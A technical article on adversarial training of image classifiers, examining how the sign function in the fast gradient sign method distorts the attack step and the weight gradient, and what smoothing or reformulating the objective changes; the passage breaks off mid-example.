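# The sign function in single-step adversarial training, and what smoothing the attack step changes

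## Adversarial training and the single-step attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. Adversarial training is the best-established defence. Before each update of the model's weights, the training program perturbs the training images to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. The update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images.

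Finding the perturbations accounts for most of the extra computing time, and the fastest method takes one step. The program computes the input gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value), discards the magnitude of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Because it jumps at zero, a tiny change in the model can flip a pixel's perturbation from one extreme to the other.

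Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the test images after FGSM had moved each pixel by 0.25. Adversarial training with FGSM lowered this error rate to 17.9% for the same kind of network. The test used the same attack as the training, which turned out to matter a great deal.

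### Budgets and norms

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one, so the problem needs a perturbation budget: a largest allowed size ε for the perturbation δ, measured in some norm. The ℓp norm of δ is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest absolute entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm equals that entry. An ℓ∞ budget of ε therefore lets every pixel change by up to ε independently of the others, so the allowed set is a box around the image. An ℓ2 budget gives a ball, where a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the rest.

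The difference is large in high dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image. The usual ℓ∞ budget lets each number change by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. A corner of the resulting box is √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from the image in Euclidean distance as the centre of a face.

Each ℓp norm has a dual, the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. The dual norm measures how far a linear function can rise within the budget. For any vector g,

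$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i g_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q.$$

### The min-max objective and FGSM

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses. For N training inputs x with labels y, weights θ and loss ℓ, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_n\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x_n+\delta_n,\,y_n;\,\theta).$$

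The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the worst allowed perturbation of each input. The outer minimisation is the training, which minimises the adversarial loss as a function of θ. If this loss is small, no perturbation within the budget does much damage on the training inputs, whatever method an attacker uses to find one. This guarantee holds only for the true inner maximum, which is NP-hard to compute for a neural network, so every practical method approximates it.

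For the outer step, Mądry and colleagues hold the perturbation found by the attack fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed input. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation is an exact maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for the usual networks and rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss on the training data still fell consistently.

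FGSM comes out of the inner problem in two lines. Write g for the input gradient at x and replace the loss by its linear approximation:

$$\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\approx \ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i .$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δ_i ranges freely between −ε and ε, so the best choice can treat the terms of the sum one at a time. The term g_i δ_i is largest at δ_i = ε when g_i is positive and at δ_i = −ε when g_i is negative. Hence

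$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, as the duality formula requires. For an entry of g that is exactly zero any allowed value would do equally well, and the sign function's value of 0 is a convention. When no entry is zero, the perturbation lands on a corner of the box, and, as Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, point out, one step has then used the whole budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the rise comes to about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry, because 3,072 small pushes all add up in the same direction.

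The sign step exactly solves the linearised problem under this ℓ∞ budget. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, it also exactly solves the original problem, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted for logistic regression. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the adversarial loss that training then minimises at each input as h(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖₁), where h is the loss as a function of the margin y·wᵀx and ‖w‖₁ is the dual norm of the weights. For a deep network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state that FGSM finds the optimum if the input gradient is constant throughout the box. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, and how closely they meet it can change during training.

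### More steps, and a random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the obvious repair when one linear approximation is not good enough for the whole box. It takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta_k,y;\theta))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π_ε is the projection back into the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε. Implementations also clip the image to the valid range of pixel values. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each. Ordinary ℓ∞ PGD still applies the sign function at every step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the natural step is the gradient rescaled to a fixed length, which keeps the relative magnitudes of its entries.

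Each attack step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update requires another of each. Ordinary training thus needs one forward and one backward pass per batch of images, FGSM training needs two of each, and PGD training with K steps needs K + 1. By this count, seven-step PGD training should take four times as long per epoch (one run through the data) as FGSM training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 104.94 seconds for seven-step PGD and 25.36 for FGSM on the same graphics card, a ratio of 4.1. They also timed "free" adversarial training, which takes both gradients from a single backward pass and reuses each batch several times. It took 13.08 seconds per epoch but needed many more epochs.

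FGSM can begin at a random point of the box instead of at the image itself. Wong and colleagues draw noise η with each entry uniform between −ε and ε, take the gradient at the noisy image, and step from there:

$$\delta=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta))\big).$$

A random start requires no additional pass, but it changes where the perturbation ends up. Plain FGSM puts every entry with a non-zero gradient on the boundary of the box. If the signs are independent of the noise, a random start with the step size Wong and colleagues recommend, α = 1.25ε, puts about five in eight entries on the boundary and leaves the rest inside. PGD usually begins with the same kind of noise.

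### Continuous, Lipschitz, smooth, ill-conditioned

Complaints about the sign step tend to say that it is "not smooth", which can mean several things. A function is continuous if its value never jumps, and differentiable at a point if it has a definite slope there. It is Lipschitz if some constant C bounds its rate of change, so that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ C|a − b| for all a and b. It is smooth, in the sense that optimisation theory needs, if its gradient is Lipschitz. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, state the last two definitions for functions of the weights. Three functions of one variable t separate the ideas:

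- sign t jumps at 0, so it is not continuous and has none of the stronger properties; everywhere else its slope is zero.
- |t| is continuous and Lipschitz with C = 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at 0, so it is not smooth.
- t² is smooth, since its slope 2t changes at a constant rate, though over the whole line it is not Lipschitz, because the slope grows without limit.

Papers define "smooth" differently. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) call a function smooth if its gradient is continuous. The slope of |t|^1.5 is continuous but changes infinitely fast at 0, so the function meets this definition but not the stricter one.

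Smoothness matters because gradient descent relies on the gradient shrinking as the minimum gets closer. For example, starting at t = 0.05 with step size 0.1, each step on t² multiplies t by 0.8, so t converges to 0. On |t|, the same start and step size make t alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever unless the step size shrinks. For a smooth function, a suitable fixed step size is enough for convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. In adversarial training, smoothness matters for both the perturbation as a function of the weights and the adversarial loss, and one may be smooth when the other is not.

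"Ill-conditioned" causes more trouble. Its strict meaning in optimisation is that the curvature differs greatly between directions. The function a² + 100b² is an example: a step size small enough for b is painfully slow for a. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) uses the word this way, and its remedy is a second-order method that in effect gives each direction its own step size. Yet a² + 100b² is perfectly smooth. In discussions of the sign step people use the word loosely, for any of three other faults:

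- a derivative that is zero, and so carries no information about how the perturbation will respond to a change in the weights;
- a gradient that jumps;
- a gradient that changes continuously but very fast.

The sign function has a zero derivative everywhere except at 0, where the function jumps. *ZeroGrad* (2021) writes this derivative as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is infinite at 0 and zero elsewhere.

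Fixing one of the sign function's faults can leave the others in place. For example, replacing sign t with the steep curve tanh(100t) removes the jump and makes the function smooth by the strict definition. But the curve still rises from −0.76 to 0.76 between t = −0.01 and t = 0.01, and at t = 0.1 its slope is below one millionth, which is hardly different from zero for training purposes.

### Measuring robustness

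Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and the figure means little without the attack and the budget. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the real thing, and a weak attack can make the bound useless. The wide residual networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are the classic case, here with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

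| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network appears almost invulnerable when tested against FGSM. Its accuracy is even higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which should raise suspicion. PGD reduces its accuracy to zero.

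Gradient masking is a general term for gradients that mislead attacks, so that a model looks robust to weak attacks but fails against strong ones. The scale of a network's output scores alone can cause it. Multiplying the scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual training loss is exactly zero in computer arithmetic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this condition. Its gradient vanished in almost every coordinate, and PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work.

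Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not hinder it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by over 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become the standard one, used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that had scored more than 120 models by 2022. Work on single-step training often reports PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, either alongside AutoAttack or instead of it.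 This PGD attack is much stronger than FGSM but less varied than AutoAttack, so robust accuracies measured with PGD and with AutoAttack are not interchangeable.

Single-step training needs such tests because robustness to multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse during training while robustness to the training attack stays high. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

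## What the sign function does to the attack and to the weight gradient

Explanations of catastrophic overfitting, and most proposed replacements for the sign step, start from one of two facts: the sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, and it has no useful derivative. An input with only four coordinates is enough to show both. Suppose its input gradient is

$$g=(1,\ 0.1,\ 0.01,\ -0.001).$$

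The sign step is then ε(1, 1, 1, −1). The gradient's first entry is a thousand times as large in magnitude as its last, yet both coordinates move by ε.

### What the lost magnitudes cost

Under the linear approximation, this step raises the loss by 1.111ε, and the first coordinate alone contributes 90% of the rise. The other three account for three quarters of the perturbation's squared length but only a tenth of the rise. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable (2020)* objects that the sign loses the information in the gradient values and enlarges the perturbation by inflating small values to ±1. Under an ℓ∞ constraint each pixel has its own budget, so the larger perturbation matters mainly to an attacker who wants the change to be hard to see.

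The usual measure of the distortion is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the step. If no entry of g is zero, it equals

$$\cos\angle(g,\mathrm{sign}(g))=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|g\|_2},$$

where d is the number of coordinates. In the example this is 1.111/(2 × 1.005) ≈ 0.55, an angle of about 56 degrees. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, derive the formula and its range. The cosine reaches 1 when all entries have the same magnitude, and it approaches 1/√d as a single entry comes to dominate. For a CIFAR-10 image the lower limit is 0.018, so the step can be almost perpendicular to the gradient. A gradient whose entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution gives about 0.80, or 37 degrees.

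The condition about zeros matters because the sign function maps zero to zero but maps any nonzero entry, however small, to ±1. If the last three entries of g were exactly zero, the step would leave those coordinates unchanged and point exactly along the gradient. If they are tiny but nonzero, each of the three moves by ε, and the cosine between the step and the gradient is about 0.5.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, turn the same quantity into a count of the coordinates that matter. They adapt the participation ratio, which physicists use to measure how localised an electron is, and define

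$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g)=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

A gradient with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere has a participation ratio of k. The example's ratio is about 1.22 out of a possible 4, so the gradient is concentrated mostly in one coordinate. The cosine above equals √(PR₁/d), so the more concentrated the gradient is, the larger the angle between it and the sign step.

When Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the ratio dropped sharply and the angle widened at the onset of catastrophic overfitting. They interpret gradient concentration as a cause of the collapse, but the timing would also fit if the collapse caused the concentration. They are more cautious in their supplementary material, where they describe a moderate rise, a drop and then a partial rebound in the ratio, and call for more experiments.

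Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* that a poor cosine makes a poor attack, and illustrate the point in two dimensions, where the sign function allows only eight directions. The picture is a little misleading, because in 3,072 dimensions the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so the sign function still allows many directions. It restricts the attack by making every coordinate with a non-zero gradient move equally far.

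Cheng and colleagues make the argument with a Taylor expansion. To first order, a step raises the loss by the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so a step along the gradient is best for a given Euclidean length. In the four-coordinate example, the sign step has length 2ε. A step of that length along g would raise the linearised loss by 2.01ε instead of 1.11ε, but it would also move the first coordinate by 1.99ε, nearly twice what the budget allows. Clipping reduces the rise to 1.02ε. The sign step achieves more because it exactly maximises the linearised loss within the box, whatever its angle to the gradient.

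The argument against the sign is stronger for multi-step attacks, whose early steps are too short for clipping to matter. But if the loss were exactly linear, repeated sign steps would still end at the best corner, so any advantage of another rule must come from the curvature of the loss or from testing the perturbation on a different model from the one that supplied the gradient. Much of the published evidence concerns attacks of the second kind, called transfer attacks. Cheng and colleagues report improvements of up to 27.5% over sign-based methods in untargeted attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks (2021)* reports that keeping magnitudes in coarse levels increased the cosine between the update computed on substitute models and the victim model's gradient by 37.8% on average. Yuan and colleagues also report higher success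 rates when the attacker has full access to the model, again with an iterative attack. These results don't show that the sign is a bad choice for a single step that uses the whole perturbation budget.

With a fixed step size, sign steps don't get shorter as the gradient shrinks. If the loss peaks inside the box, repeated steps can therefore carry a coordinate back and forth across the peak, just as gradient descent bounced around the minimum of |t|. This doesn't happen when the peak is at a corner, because clipping holds the coordinate there. *The Power of Decaying Steps (2026)* identifies the sign operation as the reason attacks with repeated sign steps fail to converge. It instead uses a separate step size for each coordinate that never increases and, under its assumptions, proves convergence at a rate of 1/√T in the number of steps T.

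### A small change in the weights, a large change in the perturbation

If a weight update changes the last entry of g from −0.001 to +0.001, the gradient turns by about a tenth of a degree. But the last coordinate of the perturbation jumps from −ε to +ε, which turns the whole perturbation by 60 degrees.

Keeping the old perturbation would barely weaken the attack. Against the new gradient, it would still raise the linearised loss by 1.109ε, compared with 1.111ε for the new perturbation. But the jump in the perturbation appears at full size in the training gradient. For example, the loss ℓ = Σ wᵢxᵢ has the weight vector w as its input gradient, so we set w = g. If the perturbation δ is held fixed during differentiation, the gradient with respect to the weights is x + δ. As w₄ passes through zero, the fourth entry of this gradient jumps from x₄ − ε to x₄ + ε.

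For a general network, flipping coordinate i from −ε to +ε changes the weight gradient, to first order in ε, by

$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

The expression contains the sensitivity of gᵢ to the weights but not gᵢ itself. An input coordinate that contributes almost nothing to the attack can therefore cause as large a jump in the weight gradient as the most important one. *ZeroGrad* attributes huge weight updates to tiny input-gradient entries and sets the perturbation to zero at those coordinates.

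A random start makes the jumps a little smaller. With the step size of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, a sign flip moves a coordinate by 1.72ε on average, and by between 1.25ε and 2ε depending on the starting noise.

In a real image, the gradient at many pixels is close to changing sign at any time, so the jumps add up. Suppose that the gradient entries before and after an update follow a joint normal distribution, and that the update turns the gradient by φ degrees. The share of entries that change sign is then φ/180. On CIFAR-10, a turn of one degree flips about 17 of the 3,072 entries, which turns the perturbation by about 8.5 degrees. A turn of ten degrees in the gradient turns the perturbation by 27 degrees. The amplification is greatest for the smallest changes, whereas a smooth attack step would respond to them in proportion.

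Real gradients are not normally distributed, and concentrated gradients have more entries near zero. In the four-coordinate example, adding noise drawn uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01 to each entry changes the first entry by at most 1% but flips the sign of the last in 45% of draws. Mehouachi and Jabari illustrate how a little gradient noise can similarly produce a wide angle between the ℓ∞ step and the gradient.

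### A derivative of zero

So far the weight gradient has treated the perturbation as a constant. In fact δ depends on the weights, because the attack computes it from the model's own input gradient. The chain rule gives the total derivative of the attacked loss:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(x+\delta(\theta),y;\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)}_{\text{direct weight gradient}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)}_{\text{implicit term}} .$$

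Ordinary adversarial training uses the direct weight gradient, which holds the perturbation fixed. The implicit term accounts for how the perturbation would change with the weights. It multiplies the implicit gradient dδ/dθ by the input gradient, evaluated at the attacked input rather than the original input.

The implicit term can be as large as the attack's whole contribution to the direct weight gradient. If the attack on the earlier loss Σ wᵢxᵢ adds a fixed multiple of the input gradient, δ = cw, the attacked loss is Σ wᵢxᵢ + c‖w‖₂². Its derivative with respect to w is x + 2cw, while holding the perturbation fixed gives x + cw. The missing cw is the implicit term, which is the product of dδ/dw, c times the identity matrix, and the input gradient w.

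For an attack that applies a function s to each gradient entry and multiplies the result by ε, the implicit gradient of coordinate i is

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{d\theta}=\varepsilon\,s'(g_i)\,\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

For the sign function, s′ is zero away from the jump, so the implicit term vanishes almost everywhere. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this for single-step training with a random start. The noise does not depend on the weights and the sign contributes no gradient, so the full derivative reduces to the ordinary single-step update. The paper uses this result to recast single-step training as an approximate solution of two nested optimisation problems.

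The weight update is the same whether the perturbation is treated as a constant or the software differentiates through the attack, because automatic differentiation libraries set the derivative of the sign function to zero everywhere, including at 0. Differentiating through the attack only adds computing time. The same is true of multi-step ℓ∞ PGD, since every step applies a sign function and the derivative of the final perturbation with respect to the weights is therefore still zero.

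The sign function's derivative is correctly zero between jumps, but it leaves out the jumps themselves. For a curved loss, these jumps affect the attacked loss as well as the weight gradient. When an entry of the clean image's gradient crosses zero, its sign flips and the attack switches to a different corner. The same gradient entry at the attacked image, where all the other pixels have moved, is generally not zero, so the two corners have different losses and the attacked loss jumps. The slope that FGSM training follows doesn't account for these jumps in the loss.

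Second derivatives also miss the jumps in the weight gradient. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes (2026)* measures sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in the weights, on fixed adversarial examples, on the grounds that differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. For FGSM, doing so would add nothing, because the additional term is zero almost everywhere. In the linear example, the curvature measured this way is exactly zero, even though the weight gradient jumps by 2ε.

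When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they noted that the sign's derivative prevents gradient descent from accounting for how the attack will respond to a change in the weights. They also trained through two differentiable attacks, one that added the scaled gradient and one that rotated the input slightly towards it. The regularising effect was much weaker than with FGSM, which they suggested might be because the new adversarial examples were easier to resist. Their comparison changed the attack's strength along with its differentiability, so it does not show what differentiating through an equally strong attack would have done. Leaving out the implicit term is not necessarily harmful, since Danskin's theorem permits it at an exact maximiser.

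### Training that depends on the implicit term

In one line of work on transfer attacks, the zero derivative stops training completely. The attacker computes perturbations on a surrogate model and hopes they will also fool an unseen target. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) train the surrogate for this purpose in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They attack the surrogate, feed the perturbed images to a set of ordinary classifiers, and adjust the surrogate's weights to raise the classifiers' loss.

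The surrogate's weights affect this objective only through the perturbation. The direct weight gradient is zero because the classifiers do not contain those weights, so only the implicit term remains. With FGSM or PGD as the attack, the implicit term is also zero, so the surrogate never changes.

Qin and colleagues therefore replace the sign during training with the sum

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|_1}+0.01\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}|g|}\Big)+0.01\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

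The first two terms supply the derivative. The sign term adds nothing to the derivative, but ensures that every pixel moves by at least a minimum amount. Dividing by the mean magnitude keeps the arctangent in the range where it is neither flat nor nearly linear. For the four-coordinate gradient, the arctangent with its factor of 2/π gives 0.83, 0.22, 0.02 and −0.002, so it compresses the magnitudes without erasing them.

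Because the sum has no natural scale, Qin and colleagues need a separate multiplier for it, which they divide over seven attack steps. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier starts at 1,600 and shrinks by a tenth every 4,000 iterations. At the initial setting, the sign term alone moves a pixel by about 2.3 brightness levels per attack step, or up to 16 in total, close to the 15 that they allow in testing. The term g/‖g‖₁ moves an average pixel by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Much of the movement therefore still comes from the sign term, although the derivative comes entirely from the other terms.

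Against eight CIFAR-10 target models, ordinary sign-based PGD on the trained surrogate had success rates between 23.3% and 54.8% higher than those of an earlier transfer attack, IR-PGD. A smooth approximation used only in training can therefore provide useful information about an attack that uses the sign. However, this surrogate was trained to produce adversarial examples that fool other models, and success at that is not evidence that the same approximation makes a model robust.

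Choosing the approximation takes some care. *Utilizing Adversarial Targeted Attacks to Boost Adversarial Robustness (2021)* describes a defence that refines each test input with a sign step, which an attacker must then differentiate through. Replacing the sign with tanh failed because the inputs to tanh covered too wide a range and the gradient vanished. In the four-coordinate example, the slope of tanh(100t) is about 99 at the smallest entry and 42 at 0.01, but practically zero at the two larger ones. The implicit gradient would therefore depend almost entirely on the two smaller coordinates, which contribute 1% of the linearised rise in the loss. Instead of using tanh, the paper's attack treated the refinement step as the identity when computing gradients.

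### Why the sign step survives

The sign step remains popular despite these faults, partly because it is optimal for a linear loss. Yuan and colleagues, who want to replace it, acknowledge that it also uses the full budget and makes the step size easy to choose.

The sign function keeps the attack step the same size when the gradient's magnitude changes. This is useful because gradient magnitudes vary greatly between images and over the course of training. In two-class logistic regression, the input gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. An image with p = 0.999 has a gradient 500 times smaller than one with p = 0.5. Adding a fixed multiple of the gradient would perturb the first image 500 times less, and the attack would weaken as the model became more confident.

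Normalising the gradient also removes the dependence on scale, but it weakens the attack. Dividing g by its largest entry and multiplying by ε gives a step that fits exactly in the box and keeps the gradient's direction. In the four-coordinate example, this step raises the linearised loss by 1.01ε, 9% less than the sign step. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed entries, it raises the loss only about a third as much as the sign step, because most entries are far smaller than the largest. Keeping the magnitudes therefore weakens the attack only slightly when the gradient is concentrated, but substantially when it is spread out.

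## Why the adversarial loss is not smooth in the weights

Some jumps in the weight gradient come from the maximisation in the training objective, so replacing the sign step would not remove them. They would remain even if the attack always found the worst perturbation. This is clearest for a linear classifier, because FGSM always finds the worst perturbation there.

### A linear classifier under a perfect attack

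Take a label y of +1 or −1, a weight vector w and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which falls as the margin y w·x grows. The FGSM perturbation, −yε sign(w), lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most that the ℓ∞ budget allows, so the adversarial loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big).$$

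The derivative of the adversarial loss with respect to wᵢ is r(ε sign(wᵢ) − y xᵢ), where r is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class on the attacked input. When wᵢ crosses zero, the derivative jumps by 2εr, so the loss is continuous but has a kink there, like |t| at 0. Averaging over the training set doesn't smooth out the kink, because every example's loss has it at wᵢ = 0.

Liu and colleagues plot the one-weight case, with a single input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). When an attack can change the input by up to ε, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)), whose slope at θ = 0 is (1 − ε)/2 on the left and (1 + ε)/2 on the right. At ε = 0.6 the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. At ε = 1.2 it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum lies at θ = 0 and the best classifier ignores its input. Liu and colleagues also prove more generally that, for linear classifiers with three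 or more classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss once ε is large enough.

‖w‖₁ is also the penalty in the Lasso, a regression method that statisticians use to set many weights to exactly zero. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* points out that ℓ∞ adversarial training of linear models produces sparse solutions in a similar way. The minimum therefore often sits on a kink, where gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps crossing back and forth.

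Under an ℓp budget, the dual norm ‖w‖_q replaces ‖w‖₁ in the formula. For p = 2, the penalty is the Euclidean length of w, whose only kink is at w = 0. For p between 2 and infinity, q lies between 1 and 2, and the derivative of ‖w‖_q with respect to wᵢ has the sign of wᵢ and a magnitude proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1). This derivative is continuous at wᵢ = 0 but has infinite slope there, so the penalty still isn't smooth in the strict sense. For p = 3, q is 1.5, and the penalty behaves near wᵢ = 0 like the earlier example |t|^1.5.

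### Moving the kinks into a constraint

For linear models, there is a way to keep the ℓ∞ budget and still have a smooth objective. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* adds a single variable t that stands in for the penalty:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N h(y_n\,w\cdot x_n-\rho t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho t\ge\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Here h is the logistic loss as a function of the margin and ρ is a positive scaling constant. Raising t can only raise the loss, so the best t is the smallest one allowed, ρt = ε‖w‖₁, and the problem has the same solution as before. The objective is now convex and smooth in w and t together. If ρ is chosen from the data, the smoothness constant depends on the inputs but not on ε.

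The non-smooth points are now in the constraint, which the algorithm enforces exactly by projecting w and t to the nearest allowed point after each gradient step. If the step has broken the constraint, the projection moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stops at zero any weight that would cross it, and raises t. A weight can therefore stay at zero instead of repeatedly crossing it. The projection takes on the order of d log d operations for d weights.

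The gain shows up in how the remaining distance to the minimum loss shrinks with the number of steps k. The paper gives these worst-case rates for convex problems:

| Method | Whole training set per step | One random example per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on FGSM examples | 1/√k | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient descent on the smooth form | 1/k | 1/√k |
| The same with acceleration (whole set) or variance reduction (random examples) | 1/k² | 1/k |

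Ignoring constants, getting within 0.001 of the minimum takes about a million steps if the error falls as 1/√k, a thousand if it falls as 1/k, and 32 if it falls as 1/k². In the paper's experiments at ε = 0.01, training on FGSM examples also converged more slowly than training with the new methods. The paper's headline timing result is for a separate linear regression solver, which took under five minutes on a wheat-genome data set, while a general-purpose convex solver took more than a day.

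The right-hand column matters more for deep learning, where every update uses a random batch. With random examples, plain gradient descent converges at the same rate on the smooth form as on the kinked one. Smoothness gives a faster rate only with variance reduction, which reuses stored gradients to cancel the sampling noise. So even in the convex case, this theory gives little reason to expect smoothing alone to speed up ordinary stochastic training. A deep network also has no formula for the worst-case loss, so the same trick can't be used directly, although the paper suggests adapting it.

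### What Danskin's theorem allows

Write Φ(θ, δ) for the loss on one input with weights θ and perturbation δ, and f(θ) for its maximum over the allowed perturbations. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, states Danskin's theorem under these conditions: the set of allowed perturbations is compact (closed and bounded, as any norm budget is), Φ is continuous, and its gradient with respect to θ exists for every δ and varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of f in a direction d is then

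$$D_d f(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ \langle d,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta,\delta)\rangle,$$

where S\*(θ) is the set of all worst perturbations at θ. If this set has only one member, f is differentiable and its gradient is the direct weight gradient at that perturbation. The implicit term is then zero, and training can ignore it without error.

The implicit term can be zero even when the perturbation changes with the weights. For the linear classifier with an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation is −yεw/‖w‖₂, which turns whenever w turns, so the implicit gradient is not zero. But the perturbation moves along the surface of the ball, at right angles to w, while the input gradient points along w, so their product is zero. Differentiating through this attack would take extra time and give the same weight update. The earlier example with δ = cw had an implicit term because that perturbation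 grew with the weights instead of staying within a fixed budget.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to attacks that fall short of the maximum loss, such as PGD. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the weight gradient can be zero at a suboptimal perturbation, which stops training.

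Replacing the sign with a smooth function can create an error in the weight update that the sign step did not have, unless training also differentiates through the attack. Between jumps, the FGSM perturbation does not change with the weights, so the implicit term is zero and the direct weight gradient is the true gradient of the FGSM-attacked loss. A smooth but inexact attack generally has a non-zero implicit term. If training holds the perturbation fixed, it omits this term, and the weight update follows the gradient of neither the adversarial loss nor the loss under the attack in use.

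### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary from Danskin's theorem. They claimed that if the direct weight gradient at any worst perturbation is non-zero, a small enough step against it lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disprove this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

Two weights and two possible perturbations are enough to see the problem. Let

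$$f(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\{-1,+1\}}\big(2\delta\theta_1+\theta_2\big)=2|\theta_1|+\theta_2 .$$

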